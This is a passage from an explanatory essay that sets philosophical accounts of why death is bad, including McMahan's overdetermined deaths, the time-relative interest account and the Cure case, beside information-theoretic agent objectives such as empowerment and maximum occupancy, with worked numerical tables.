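$A$ is the sequence of actions the agent takes within the horizon, and $S$ is the outcome, meaning what the agent senses at the end. $H(S)$ is the entropy of $S$, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits. $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The difference between the two, $I(A;S)$, is the mutual information between actions and outcomes, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

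The subtraction removes any variety the agent does not control. Tiomkin and colleagues give the example of a television screen showing white noise. The pictures are extremely varied, but knowing the viewer's actions does not help predict them, so the two entropies are equal and the mutual information is 0. In a world without chance, the actions determine the outcome, so $H(S \mid A)$ is 0 and the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

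The remaining part, $\max_{p(a)}$, means that the formula uses whichever probabilities of choosing each sequence make the mutual information largest. The agent does not have to act on these probabilities. Jung and colleagues show why the maximum matters with a world of three states, including a "dead" state that the agent can never leave. In the state next to it, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other takes it into the dead state. Over five steps there are 32 sequences, and 31 of them end in death. An agent that chose among all 32 with equal probability would almost always die, and the mutual information would be only about 0.2 bits. If it instead chose the one safe sequence half the time and a fatal sequence the other half, the two outcomes would be equally likely and the mutual information would be 1 bit. The empowerment of this state is therefore 1 bit, however long the horizon.

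That bit is the choice between living and dying, so the agent's own death counts as one of the outcomes it can bring about.

### Beside a cliff

The maze agent, which can move in four directions or stay put, illustrates this effect. On open floor, it can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps. Suppose instead that it stands in the last row before a long, straight cliff, where stepping over the edge is fatal, and that all deaths count as the same state. With one step, it can reach four cells or die, which makes five outcomes, as many as on open floor. With two steps, it can reach nine cells or die, which makes ten outcomes, compared with 13 on open floor. The table adds a harmless wall for comparison.

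| Steps | Open floor | Beside a cliff | Beside a wall | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 outcomes (2.32 bits) | 5 (2.32) | 4 (2.00) | 1 (0) |
| 2 | 13 (3.70) | 10 (3.32) | 9 (3.17) | 1 (0) |
| 3 | 25 (4.64) | 17 (4.09) | 16 (4.00) | 1 (0) |

An agent next to the cliff always has one more possible outcome than an agent next to the wall, because it can also die. By this measure, an agent is slightly better off next to a fatal drop than next to a harmless wall.

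A controller like the one that balanced the pole would still not step over the edge, because it scores the state that each action leads to, and that step leads to a score of 0. But with a one-step horizon it has no reason to move back from the edge, since it has 2.32 bits there, the same as anywhere else in the open. With a two-step horizon, moving back by one row raises the number of outcomes from 10 to 13, the same as on open floor, and moving back further adds nothing. The distance the agent keeps from the cliff therefore depends on its horizon.

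The figures also depend on how the modeller records a death. If the last sensor reading showed where the agent had fallen, each landing place would count separately, and an agent beside the cliff could bring about 12 outcomes in two steps, only one fewer than on open floor. If the modeller instead assumed that a dead agent senses nothing, every death would give the same blank reading, which the formula would still count once because it differs from every other reading. If the modeller left death out of the count, the cliff would score the same as the wall.

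### How many options make up for a risk of death?

So far the agent has died only when it chose a fatal action. Suppose instead that whatever it chooses, it dies with probability $p$ before the end of the horizon, and otherwise ends up exactly where it meant to go. Information theorists call a link like this an erasure channel, because each message either arrives intact or disappears. If the agent has $k$ destinations to choose from, then:

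$$\text{empowerment} = (1-p)\log_2 k$$

This follows from the definition. Let $h$ be the uncertainty about whether the agent will survive. The agent's actions do not affect whether it survives, so someone who knows the actions still has uncertainty $h$, and $H(S \mid A) = h$. The mutual information is largest when the agent chooses all $k$ destinations equally often. Someone who does not know the actions is then uncertain about whether the agent survives and about which of $k$ cells it is in if it does, so $H(S) = h + (1-p)\log_2 k$. Subtracting $H(S \mid A)$ from $H(S)$ leaves $(1-p)\log_2 k$.

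The calculation that follows is original and does not come from the papers on empowerment. Compare a safe position, from which an agent can reach 25 cells, with a dangerous one. The dangerous position matches the safe one when it offers $25^{1/(1-p)}$ cells. Rounded up to whole cells, this gives:

| Risk of death | Cells needed to match 25 safe ones |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26 |
| 10% | 36 |
| 50% | 625 |
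| 90% | about 95 trillion |

One extra cell is enough to offset a 1 percent risk of death, and eleven are enough to offset a 10 percent risk. Offsetting a very high risk takes an enormous number of options, but only certain death cannot be offset at all.

The same trade-off appears when a controller chooses its next action. For worlds with chance, the most straightforward rule that Salge and colleagues describe is to choose the action with the highest expected empowerment, weighting each possible next state by its probability. Death adds nothing to the expected value. Suppose one room offers 25 reachable cells, and another offers 36 but kills one in ten visitors at the door. The second room's expected empowerment is 0.9 × 5.17, or about 4.65 bits, slightly more than the safe room's 4.64 bits, so the controller chooses the dangerous room.

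Accepting some risk of death isn't necessarily a mistake. A deprivation account can explain why it is reasonable to drive a long distance to a wedding, if the benefit is large enough compared with the small chance of losing the rest of one's life. But on that account, eleven more cells can make up for a 10 percent risk of death only if having them would improve the person's life enough, while on the option-loss account they can make up for it even if they are all empty.

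### The same score without dying

An agent scores 0 when nothing it can do will make a difference that it can sense. Death is one way this can happen, but the formula doesn't treat it as a special case. An agent that can move freely but has lost all its senses also scores 0, whatever it does to the world around it.

Salge and colleagues note that an agent's empowerment can vanish when it cannot distinguish between situations, even though it would have some control if it could. Suppose there are two kinds of room, each with two levers. In one kind the left lever turns on a light, and in the other the right lever does. An agent that knows which kind of room it is in has 1 bit of empowerment. If it cannot tell, and both kinds are equally common, each lever turns on the light half the time, so its choice of lever carries no information about the light.

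A temporary loss of control can also get the same score as death. If a patient is under anaesthetic for three hours and the horizon is one hour, her empowerment is 0 for the first two hours, just as if she had died. With a horizon of a day, the calculation includes what she can do after she wakes up. Most people think it matters a great deal that she will wake up, but her score reflects this only if the horizon is long enough.

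The equal scores are plausible for some conditions, such as the permanent coma Nagel describes. They are much harder to accept for the woman who is completely paralysed but awake and content. She has lost everything that the formula counts, but she can still enjoy music or the company of her family. A defender of the option-loss account could say that she still controls her attention and her thoughts. If the model includes these as actions whose effects she can sense, she scores more than 0. But then her score depends on how many different things she can think about, and her enjoyment of the music still doesn't count.

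Someone who defends the option-loss account as a theory of why death is bad would also have to restrict it to beings that can fare well or badly. A bicycle loses all its empowerment when it falls over, but nobody thinks the fall is bad for the bicycle. Like the bag of concrete in the argument about Hilda's welfare level, a bicycle is something for which nothing is good or bad. The restriction is sensible, but it relies on an idea of welfare that the formula leaves out. And if a being can fare well or badly, it is natural to ask whether death is bad for it because of the welfare it loses.

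### Staying alive to keep moving

A newer objective also gives death a score of zero, but for a somewhat different reason. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose what they call the maximum occupancy principle. On this principle, an agent aims to follow as varied a path as possible through the actions and states open to it. Food is useful because it provides the energy to keep moving, and survival matters only because an agent has to be alive to go on doing new things. The value of being in a state $s$ is:

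$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\right)\right]$$

At each future step $t$, the agent gets credit for how unpredictable its next action is and, if $\beta$ is above zero, for how unpredictable the result is. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each kind of unpredictability counts, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the paths the agent might take. In an absorbing state the agent can only stay where it is, so every term is 0.

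Unlike empowerment, which measures what an agent could do, this objective rewards the agent for behaving in varied ways. It also adds up rewards over the whole future, which brings it closer to the life comparative account. Take an agent that always has five moves to choose from in a world without chance, and set $\alpha$ to 1, $\beta$ to 0 and $\gamma$ to 0.9. If the agent never dies, its value is 2.32 / (1 − 0.9), or about 23.2 bits. If it dies after three moves, its value is 2.32 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 6.3 bits. Death therefore reduces its value by 16.9 bits, and the reduction would be smaller if death came later. The subtraction is the same as in Hilda's case, but the totals measure variety instead of welfare.

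An agent of this kind will also risk its life for more options, but it needs a larger gain than an agent that maximizes one-step empowerment. If every step carries a 10 percent risk of death, the value becomes $\log_2 k / (1 - 0.9 \times 0.9)$, where $k$ is the number of moves available at each step. By this report's own calculation, the agent needs 22 moves at every step to be as well off as with five safe ones. An agent that maximized one-step empowerment would accept the same risk at every step for six outcomes instead of five.

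Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, tested the two kinds of agent in the same five-by-five grid, with food sources in two opposite corners. The agent loses one unit of energy with each step and has to visit a source to find out whether food is there. If its energy reaches zero, it "dies" and can only stay where it is. The agent that maximized occupancy explored widely and moved back and forth between the two sources, while the one that maximized empowerment mostly stayed near one of them.

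Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also tested active inference, a method in which the agent tries to reach states set in advance as preferred and to reduce its uncertainty about the world. This agent also stayed mostly around a single source. The designers had to make death undesirable to it by including a preference against running out of energy. The occupancy agent needed no such preference, because a dead agent can no longer vary its actions.

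Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that treating death as having zero entropy makes sense only in toy models. When a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and the entropy of the whole system rises. An agent that values entropy should then find death attractive, unless the model already separates the agent from its environment. In an invented example, a dead body moves at random among eight equally likely states at each step. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, death earns 3 bits a step, more than the 2.32 bits a living agent gets from choosing among five moves in a world without chance.

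As Kiefer acknowledges, the experiments by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 by default, so that only the variety of the agent's own actions counts, and a corpse takes no actions. Empowerment also avoids the problem, because the agent does not control how its body decays, just as a viewer does not control the noise on a television screen. But both replies work only if someone has already decided which events count as the agent's actions, and this is the hidden assumption Kiefer points to. The aversion to death depends on modelling choices like this one. In the bicycle simulation, for instance, the controller avoids leaning more than 12 degrees because every control is useless beyond that point in the model, whereas a real rider could put a foot down.

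## A soldier shot a moment before a second bullet

Hilda's story specified the thirty years she would have had if she had not died in 2008. For a real death, someone has to work out what the comparison life would have been, and the answer can reduce the loss from decades to seconds. McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), imagines a young officer in the charge of the Light Brigade, a British cavalry attack in the Crimean War. A soldier named Ivan shoots him dead, but another soldier, Boris, would otherwise have killed him within a few seconds. Most people would say that the officer lost most of a lifetime, yet it seems that Ivan's bullet deprived him of only those few seconds.

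McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) adds the case of a twenty-year-old man who absentmindedly steps off the kerb in front of a bus and dies instantly. The autopsy finds an aneurysm, a weak bulge in a brain artery, that would certainly have burst and killed him within a week. Nobody would expect this finding to comfort his mother. Deaths like these are called overdetermined, because if the actual cause had not killed the person, another soon would have.

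McMahan supposes that without the bus or the aneurysm, the man would have died of a heart attack at sixty, and that without the heart attack he would have died of a stroke at eighty. If each further year would have been worth 8 units of welfare, like Hilda's good years, his loss depends on how many of these causes we imagine away:

| Causes imagined away | Further life | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 1 week | 0.15 units |
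| Bus and aneurysm | 40 years | 320 units |
| Bus, aneurysm and heart attack | 60 years | 480 units |

Read strictly, the life comparative account asks what would have happened without this particular death, which gives the first row.

### Removing the whole chain of causes

In 1988, McMahan wanted a single overall judgment of each death. He started from a theory of "what if" statements associated with the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. To find out what would have happened without an event, we consider the possible world most like ours in which it does not occur. For the officer, this could be a world in which Ivan's bullet only grazes him and Boris then kills him, so the theory doesn't solve the problem by itself.

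McMahan therefore proposed imagining that the whole "transitive cause" of a death never happened, along with anything that depended on it. The transitive cause is the chain of causes behind the death: the immediate cause, the cause of that cause, and so on. The officer's chain includes the battle and the war, and without the war Boris would not have been aiming at him. It doesn't include background conditions such as Ivan's birth or the oxygen he breathed, although the shooting depended on those too. McMahan admits that he has no analysis of the difference between a cause and a background condition and relies on our intuitive sense of it.

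Under the rule, the officer loses decades of life, but Joe, who dies at twenty-nine and a half when a bus hits him, loses two months at most. Joe had a disease without symptoms that would have killed him within two months. The disease played no part in the accident, so it remains when we remove the accident's causes.

This verdict has some support. Suppose a bystander knows about the disease and can pull only one person out of the bus's path, either Joe or a healthy man who has just turned thirty. It seems better to save the healthy man, because he has more to lose. But Joe's mother could reply that everyone would have called it a tragedy if the disease had killed her son two months later, so it is hard to see how dying earlier could be less bad. McMahan accepts that Joe suffered a terrible misfortune but denies that it consisted in his death alone. The bus took two months from him. He lost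 the decades after that because of both the bus and the disease that would otherwise have killed him.

### A comparison for each purpose

By 2002, McMahan no longer thought that every death has a single correct comparison life. He describes a child exposed to radiation by a leak from a nuclear power plant. The child later develops leukaemia as a result, and at twenty he dies of a haemorrhage. He would have lived a few more days in pain if the haemorrhage had been prevented, and would have had a long life if he had never had cancer. A doctor deciding whether to prevent the haemorrhage should compare death with those few days, or with several years of remission if a new treatment offered them. The patient's family can be both relieved and devastated, because each reaction rests on a different comparison.

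John Broome goes further. He thinks that a death at 82 is better than some alternatives and worse than others, and that once we have listed these, we learn nothing more by asking whether it is simply bad. McMahan finds this puzzling, because a single comparison usually seems enough. If a healthy pedestrian steps in front of a bus and is killed, we compare his death with the life he would have had if he had looked. With a shorter step, he might have survived with brain damage and constant pain, but this possibility does not make his death seem less tragic.

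McMahan therefore tries to describe how people choose a comparison. They tend to imagine that the cause of death was completely absent and to pick the best future that was open to the person. They also keep the person's earlier life as it was and ignore fanciful possibilities such as a rescue by aliens. These criteria can conflict, and he says that how people resolve them "seems to be more a matter of psychology than of rationality".

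Keeping the past fixed makes the comparison more natural than it was under the 1988 rule. We can imagine the officer riding to another part of the battlefield, out of range of both guns, without also imagining that the Crimean War never happened. Likewise, if a disease slowly disables a woman over decades and then kills her, we compare her death with living on with her disability. Under the 1988 rule, we would have compared it with a life in which she never had the disease.

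Under the newer criteria, the young man with the aneurysm still loses little by dying, because every natural way of imagining the bus accident away leaves the aneurysm in place. In 1988, McMahan treated the separate causal histories of the two threats as an important difference between the young man's case and the officer's. In 2002, he thought this difference too slight to explain how the officer's death could be tragic when the young man's was hardly bad.

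### Who or what took the other forty years?

Fred Feldman's solution is to say that the officer's misfortune was dying young, so we should compare his life with the nearest one in which he does not die young. McMahan objects that this changes the subject from a particular death to a type of event. It also seems arbitrary to compare the officer's life with one that lasts past youth rather than one that lasts to old age.

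Another solution generalizes an argument Joe's mother could give. The aneurysm would have taken forty years from the young man. The bus killed him a week earlier, so it must have taken those forty years and the week as well. But the same reasoning applies to the heart attack at sixty and the stroke at eighty, and it is hard to say where it should stop. If it stops at a normal lifespan, nobody who has lived longer than that can lose anything by dying. McMahan also considers stopping at the longest possible human life. In his example, the maximum is 140 and a man dies at sixty of an illness that would have worsened, making the last forty years before 140 so painful that they outweighed all the good years before them. His death at sixty would then count as good for him because it spared him an old age he was never going to reach.

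Matthew Hanser gives a different reason for attributing the larger loss to the actual death. In his example, a murderer kills someone moments before a group of Mafia hit men would have done so. Hanser argues that the victim has lost the prime of his life, and that the hit men cannot have caused this loss because they did nothing to him. McMahan replies that the victim would not have had those years even if the murderer had not killed him. He suspects that we blame the murderer for the whole loss because the killing was so wrong, but it would be wrong to murder even someone who had only minutes to live.

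McMahan instead distinguishes the loss due to a death from the person's "overall loss", which is all the good he had in prospect that his death and other causes took away. On this view, the autopsy doesn't reduce the young man's overall loss, which explains why his mother has no reason to feel better. One week of that loss is due to the bus, and the other forty years are due to the bus together with the aneurysm that would otherwise have killed him.

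Dividing an overall loss among its causes is harder. In another of McMahan's cases, an accident leaves a man of twenty with severe brain damage, and an unrelated earthquake kills him a week later. Suppose his remaining forty years would have been worth 320 units without the injury and 20 units with it. Given that the earthquake was coming, the accident spoiled only one week, a loss of about 0.15 units. Given the brain damage, the earthquake deprived him of only 20 units. Each calculation is reasonable, but together they leave out about 300 units of his loss. We could assign those 300 units to the accident, but he would have lost them in the earthquake a week later anyway. McMahan leaves the problem unsolved.

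Travis Timmerman (2016) accepts that such a death is only slightly bad, but he distinguishes how bad a death is from how much we should lament it. If the two can differ, the mother's grief may be entirely appropriate without being evidence that the bus deprived her son of forty years. This distinction leaves open what makes her grief appropriate. The overall loss is a natural answer, and someone who accepts it can agree with both Timmerman and McMahan that the death itself deprived the young man of only a week.

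### Good things that were never in prospect

Overall losses could easily become too large. If we can imagine away the bus and the aneurysm, we could also imagine away ageing and every disease, and then everyone who dies would have lost an almost unlimited future. This is the problem of harmless preclusion again, in which comparing lives implies harms where there seem to be none, such as the harm of not being a genius.

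McMahan responds with his Realism Condition, which builds on Nagel's idea that missing out on a possibility is not a misfortune if the possibility was too remote. Under this condition, a person loses a good only if it was a real prospect and something then prevented it. The young man would have had forty more years if he had looked before crossing and doctors had found and repaired his aneurysm before it burst, and both were ordinary possibilities.

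Kai Draper's suggestion that missing an improbable good is harmless gives a less clear answer here. Forty more years were likely for the man given only that he was twenty and seemed healthy, but extremely unlikely given that he also had an untreated aneurysm that was certain to burst within the week. We have to decide whether to count the aneurysm before we can use probability to decide whether he lost those years. This is the same choice that separates the first two rows of the table.

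According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel mentions another limit on what counts as a misfortune: we might not regard a limitation as one if it is normal for the species. That would explain why ordinary intelligence isn't a misfortune, while still allowing that dying at twenty is.

Species norms may also help with a case that is a problem for the Realism Condition. Progeria is a rare condition that resembles very rapid ageing, and McMahan supposes for the sake of argument that it works just as normal ageing does. A child who dies of it at twelve then had no more good to look forward to than someone who dies at the limit of human life, so the Realism Condition implies that the child loses nothing by dying. McMahan still thinks it is a grave misfortune for the child to have run out of possibilities for good after getting so little from life.

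### The officer's options

McMahan considers judging a death by the opportunities it takes away, because it is difficult to know what goods a person would have had. We may not know whether the young leukaemia patient would have become a father, but we can say that his death denied him the opportunity. This resembles the option-loss account, but McMahan points out that it still requires a comparison with the life the patient would otherwise have had. If he would have been unable to have children anyway, his death did not take that opportunity from him.

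The comparison for empowerment comes from a model of what can follow from the officer's present state. Suppose he can move like the agent in the maze, one step per second, and that Boris's bullet will kill him at the third step whatever he does. With a horizon of two steps, he can reach 13 squares just before Ivan fires, so Ivan's bullet lowers his empowerment by 3.70 bits. With a horizon of three steps, every sequence of actions ends in death, so his empowerment is already 0 and Ivan's bullet does not lower it.

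A deprivation account would still count the few seconds before Boris's bullet arrived. Empowerment leaves them out because it counts only the states an agent can be in at the end of the horizon. In Joe's case, a horizon of three months makes his last two months count for nothing. (The maximum occupancy principle adds up value at every step, so it would give those months some weight.)

The result also depends on how the modeller represents Boris. If his bullet has a 90 percent chance of killing the officer whatever the officer does, the three-step figure is 0.1 × log₂ 25, or about 0.46 bits. If the officer can instead save himself by riding to one sheltered square, he controls whether he lives or dies, and the figure is 1 bit.

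The modeller faces a similar choice with the young man who has the aneurysm. A model based on what his doctors knew would leave out the aneurysm, and with a horizon of a year, the bus would take away a great many of his options. If the modeller added the aneurysm after the autopsy and assumed that nothing the man did could save him, the loss with the same horizon would be 0. These two models correspond to the first two rows of the earlier table, except that the week he would otherwise have lived now adds nothing to the loss.

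A modeller thus has to choose the comparison before calculating anything, but may choose it for reasons unrelated to the badness of death. Jung and colleagues, for instance, chose the shortest horizon that made their controllers behave as they wanted. This is a sensible way to tune a machine, but a defender of the option-loss account as a theory of why death is bad would need an argument for their choice of model and horizon.

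Harmless preclusion affects the option measure only in some cases. A person who has never been a genius loses no empowerment by not being one, because the formula starts from the abilities she actually has. But if the owner of the winning lottery ticket is about to give it away, a model can already include the states the intended recipient could reach with the money. If the ticket would raise the number of reachable states from eight to sixteen, the owner's fatal stroke reduces the recipient's empowerment by 1 bit, even though it doesn't seem to harm the recipient.

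## A newborn, an adult and a cure that erases memory

On the life comparative account, the worst time to die is just after a life begins. Suppose a normal life contains eighty good years. A newborn who dies loses all eighty and an adult who dies at twenty-five loses fifty-five, so the newborn's death is worse for the one who dies. Death before birth is worse still, if the individual already exists. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, suggests that we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, between 22 and 28 weeks after conception. He finds it hard to believe that dying at 28 weeks is a greater misfortune for a fetus than dying at fifteen is for a teenager.

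This verdict can affect how health services spend money. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much harm each disease does around the world, originally weighted deaths by age and gave less weight to distant years, so an adolescent's death could count for more than a newborn's. The study later dropped these adjustments and measured every death from birth onwards by the years of life lost. McMahan points out in his *Foreword* to a collection of essays on the subject that a death just after birth then counts for more than any later death, while a death just before birth counts for nothing, even though the same individual could have died on either day. On these assumptions, saving some very premature babies could take priority over saving a larger number of ten-year-olds, which McMahan calls "a terrible mistake".

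### Why care about your own future?

McMahan's alternative starts from an argument by Derek Parfit about self-interest. People have a special concern for their own future, different in kind from their concern for others. Parfit's case of Division challenges the obvious explanation for this concern, which is identity. On that explanation, I dread next week's operation because the patient will be me.

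In McMahan's version, one of a set of identical triplets has a fatally injured body but an intact brain. His brothers' bodies are healthy, but their cerebral hemispheres have been destroyed. A surgeon transplants one of the first man's hemispheres into each brother. People can survive the loss of a hemisphere, so if the surgeon had transplanted only one and destroyed the other, the man would have survived in that brother's body. After both transplants, two people wake up with his memories and character. They are different people, so he cannot be both of them, and nothing makes him one of them rather than the other. Parfit concludes that he has ceased to exist.

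But what has happened to him seems nothing like an ordinary death. Before the operation, he could reasonably look forward to what each of the two would enjoy, and dread what each would suffer, much as he would if he were going to survive. If so, it can be rational to have this kind of concern for someone who will not be you. Parfit argues that the concern rests on the relations that normally make someone the same person over time, which in Division hold between him and each of the two.

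In real life these relations hold only within a single person. Distinguishing them from identity still matters because they come in degrees, while identity is all or nothing. A newborn and a woman of forty can be the same individual even if the ties between them are very weak.

Parfit relied on two of the three prudential unity relations, psychological connections and psychological continuity. Continuity can outlast direct connections. For example, a woman of seventy may remember nothing from age six but still remember being thirty, when she could remember being six.

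McMahan adds the third, continuity of the capacity for consciousness. Suppose a process will erase all your memories, beliefs and desires while your brain stays conscious, and someone will torture your body right afterwards. It seems rational to fear the torture, although no psychological connection or continuity would survive. He thinks a continuing capacity for consciousness, by itself, justifies much weaker concern, if any, about future benefits, especially distant ones.

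McMahan also disagrees with Parfit about what counts as a connection. Parfit came to believe that if someone painlessly destroyed your body and created a perfect replica at the same moment, that would be as good for you as ordinary survival. McMahan requires the earlier and later mental states to belong to the same functioning brain tissue. On his view, you would have no self-interested reason to care about the replica's future.

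Dennis McKerlie pointed out a gap in McMahan's argument in a 2005 review of *The Ethics of Killing*. Parfit could explain why memory and character matter to self-interest, because he thought personal identity consisted in such psychological ties. McMahan thinks it consists in the continuity of the brain areas that support consciousness, which can persist after every memory is gone. He therefore needs another reason to think that memory and character matter, and he appeals to examples, mainly a case called the Cure.

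### Weighing the lost years

The time-relative interest account can be written as a weighted sum:

$$\text{harm of the death} = \sum_t w_t\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the good the person would have had in year $t$, and $w_t$ is the strength of the ties between her at death and herself in that year. *O dano da morte* (Dossena 2024), a recent defence of the account, attributes this multiplication by a number between 0 and 1 to *The Ethics of Killing*, though McMahan's later essays leave the exact function open. If every $w_t$ is 1, the formula gives the same result as the life comparative account.

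The weights in this table are invented, and every good year is worth 1.

| Age at death | Good years lost | Average weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 80 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 5 | 75 | 0.60 | 45 |
| 25 | 55 | 0.75 | about 41 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.85 | 17 |

The newborn's weight is low because it doesn't know it has a future, makes no plans and will remember nothing of its present life. The sixty-year-old's average is the highest because all the years he loses are fairly close. How much ties weaken over time matters much more in very long lives. The newborn's death would be worse than the adult's only if the newborn's average weight exceeded 0.51, so the comparison doesn't depend on precise figures.

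The figures matter more for deciding the worst age to die. In *Age and Death*, Millum (2015) uses "gradualism" for views on which the badness of death rises during childhood and later falls. McMahan was unsure when it peaks, but allowed that it might be before adolescence. Millum argues that death is already very bad for a normal five-year-old, because she understands past and future, has lasting memories and close friends, and may have interests that she will keep all her life. With a weight of 0.60, the five-year-old's death is the worst in the table, but with 0.50 her loss falls to 37.5 and the twenty-five-year-old's death is the worst. Nobody can measure these weights that precisely.

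Gradualism doesn't depend on Parfit's argument, either. As Millum notes, Peter Singer's view that killing a person thwarts her preferences about the future also implies that death matters more as those preferences develop. So does Joel Feinberg's emphasis on long-term aims such as writing a book or raising a family. Someone could therefore reject McMahan's explanation and still accept the general pattern in his table.

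### Five years or sixty

In the Cure, a twenty-year-old patient has a disease that will kill her within five years, without causing pain or disability. A treatment reliably cures it but causes total amnesia and a radical change of personality. People who have taken it usually live long and happy lives, with very different desires and values. If she takes it, she can expect about sixty more years, which by themselves would be better than her whole life would be if she refused.

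Suppose each year is worth 1 whatever the patient chooses. Her ties to the next five years have an average weight of 0.95 without treatment. Treatment leaves only continuity of consciousness, with a weight of 0.05. Suppose also that the option measure has a horizon of ten years, and that the treated patient could reach 1,024 distinguishable states by then.

| Measure | Refuse | Take the cure | Favours |
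|---|---|---|---|
| Life comparative account | 5 | 60 | the cure |
| Time-relative interest account | 4.75 | 3 | refusal |
| Option-loss account | 0 bits | 10 bits | the cure |

According to Dossena, McMahan expected most people to be at least sceptical about taking the cure and many to oppose it strongly. The second row explains their reluctance. The patient herself would live the sixty years, since her brain would still be conscious, but they would matter to her now almost as little as a stranger's happiness.

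This result depends heavily on the numbers chosen, though. If the weight after treatment were 0.08 instead of 0.05, the cure would score 4.8 and narrowly win. It would also win with the weight at 0.05 if each treated year were 1.6 times as good as an untreated one. A defender can set the weight at zero for distant benefits, but McMahan leaves open whether bare continuity of consciousness supports any concern for them. The case gives good reason to think that memory and character matter to self-interest, but much weaker reason for any particular weight.

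The reluctance may also have other explanations. A patient who loves her partner and wants to finish her degree may refuse because the treatment would end both the relationship and the ambition, whereas refusing would give her five years for them. On a desire theory of well-being, fulfilling these desires could make the shorter life better than the arithmetic suggests. But McMahan can stipulate that the longer life would be better even after counting such losses. If the patient should still refuse, the reason must involve her relation to that life as well as its quality.

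The option measure favours the cure because it counts what the patient can do, regardless of whether she remains the same person. Without treatment she will certainly be dead in ten years, whatever she does, so her empowerment over that horizon is already 0. Her new character could lead her to make different choices, but it wouldn't change the number of states she could reach. Over a one-year horizon, treatment and refusal could tie. If the amnesia also removed skills and halved the number of states within reach, she would have 9 bits with treatment and 10 without it, and the measure would favour refusal. The difference would reflect lost abilities, such as speaking French or driving a car, and a treatment that erased her character but left her skills intact would not reduce her empowerment.

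The maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for varied behaviour over its whole future, gives later steps less weight, but unlike McMahan's view, it discounts them only by how far away they are. With yearly steps, a discount factor of 0.9 and equal variety each year, five years score 4.1 times as much as one year and sixty years score almost 10 times as much, with or without amnesia.

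### Miscarriage as evidence

In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan argues that if identity were what mattered, it would be very important to prevent the existence of an individual who would die within seconds, since this would prevent the worst of all deaths. Ben Bradley defends the life comparative account by replying that preventing a great harm isn't always important. Preventing this individual's existence would not give him the eighty years that death takes away. Similarly, if a doctor cures you of a fatal disease and an unrelated illness kills you ten years later, the cure made the later death possible, but the doctor didn't deprive you of anything.

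Millum accepts this reply but thinks McMahan has a better argument. Many people believe that we begin to exist at conception. In 2008 the United States had about 1.1 million miscarriages and stillbirths, compared with about 2.5 million other deaths. If people thought each lost fetus suffered a greater harm than a young adult who dies, we would expect them to demand far more research into preventing miscarriage. They don't, which suggests that they think the fetus's loss is small.

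Bradley could also answer that the harm is enormous but matters less morally because a fetus has a lower moral status. Millum objects that we usually reason in the other direction, starting from how bad a harm is for the victim and then judging how much it matters. But we would expect low spending on miscarriage under either explanation. Low spending might also show that many people who say an embryo is one of us don't fully believe it. The evidence therefore shows more clearly that people don't treat these deaths as tragedies than why they don't.

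### Which moment should we judge from?

An interest that varies over time can lead to conflicting advice. John Broome imagines a doctor with two patients, a newborn and a young adult. Each has a disease that will kill her in thirty years unless the doctor treats it now, and the doctor can treat only one of them. If the adult is twenty-five and both would otherwise live to eighty, the baby stands to lose fifty years and the adult twenty-five. With illustrative weights:

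| Judged from | Baby's interest | Adult's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 | 25 × 0.60 = 15 |
| Thirty years from now | 50 × 0.75 = 37.5 | 25 × 0.85 = about 21 |

Today the doctor should apparently treat the adult, but in thirty years she should reverse that decision if she can. Broome thinks this is incoherent. Millum replies that the account measures a death by the victim's interests when she dies, so the doctor should treat the baby now. He compares two people who plant bombs in a kindergarten, one bomb set to explode tomorrow and the other in six years. They are equally guilty of murder, even though the second bomber's victims don't exist yet. Dossena reaches the same verdict by counting the interests each patient will have in thirty years, whichever one the doctor treats.

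This answers the doctor's problem, but Broome has a related objection about a single person. Suppose a woman at ninety-five would remember much of her life at thirty but little of her life at ninety. A painful treatment that would let her reach ninety-five could then be against her interest at ninety, even though at thirty it was in her interest to ensure she would have it. McMahan replies that this memory pattern is impossible. If her brain holds memories from thirty when she is ninety-five, it must also hold them at ninety, even if she cannot retrieve them then. He admits that changes of belief could produce a better example, such as an atheist who converts to Christianity at ninety and reverts by ninety-five.

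But he doesn't think such conflicts are irrational. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who signs away estates he will later inherit, because he expects to lose his ideals and want to keep the land. Many readers think it is reasonable for him to act against his later interests.

Broome also argues that one interpretation of the account ranks lives in a circle. If we write a life as its welfare in successive periods, the life (1, −1, 4) has a total of 4 and is better than (1, 1, 1), which is better than the single-period life (1). But if, at the end of the first period, the person's ties to the next two have weights of 0.9 and 0.2, the rest of the first life is worth −0.9 + 0.8 = −0.1 to her. Dying then seems better, which would put (1) above (1, −1, 4). McMahan answers that the first two comparisons concern the goodness of whole lives, while the last concerns a person's interest at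 one time. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that we can't use the account to work out how much worse a death makes someone's life. He accepts this and says that the account instead describes what it is rational for people to care about, for their own sake, at particular times.

### When illness seems worse than death

Millum raises a further problem using disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Suppose doctors can save a newborn, but only by leaving her with a disability that makes each year half as good. He gives her ties to her future a weight of 0.25, so losing 80 years by dying counts as 80 × 0.25 = 20 DALYs. Living those 80 years with the disability counts as 80 × 0.5 = 40, because it affects her throughout her life, including the years when those ties are strong. The disability then seems twice as bad as death, even though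 her life with it would be well worth living.

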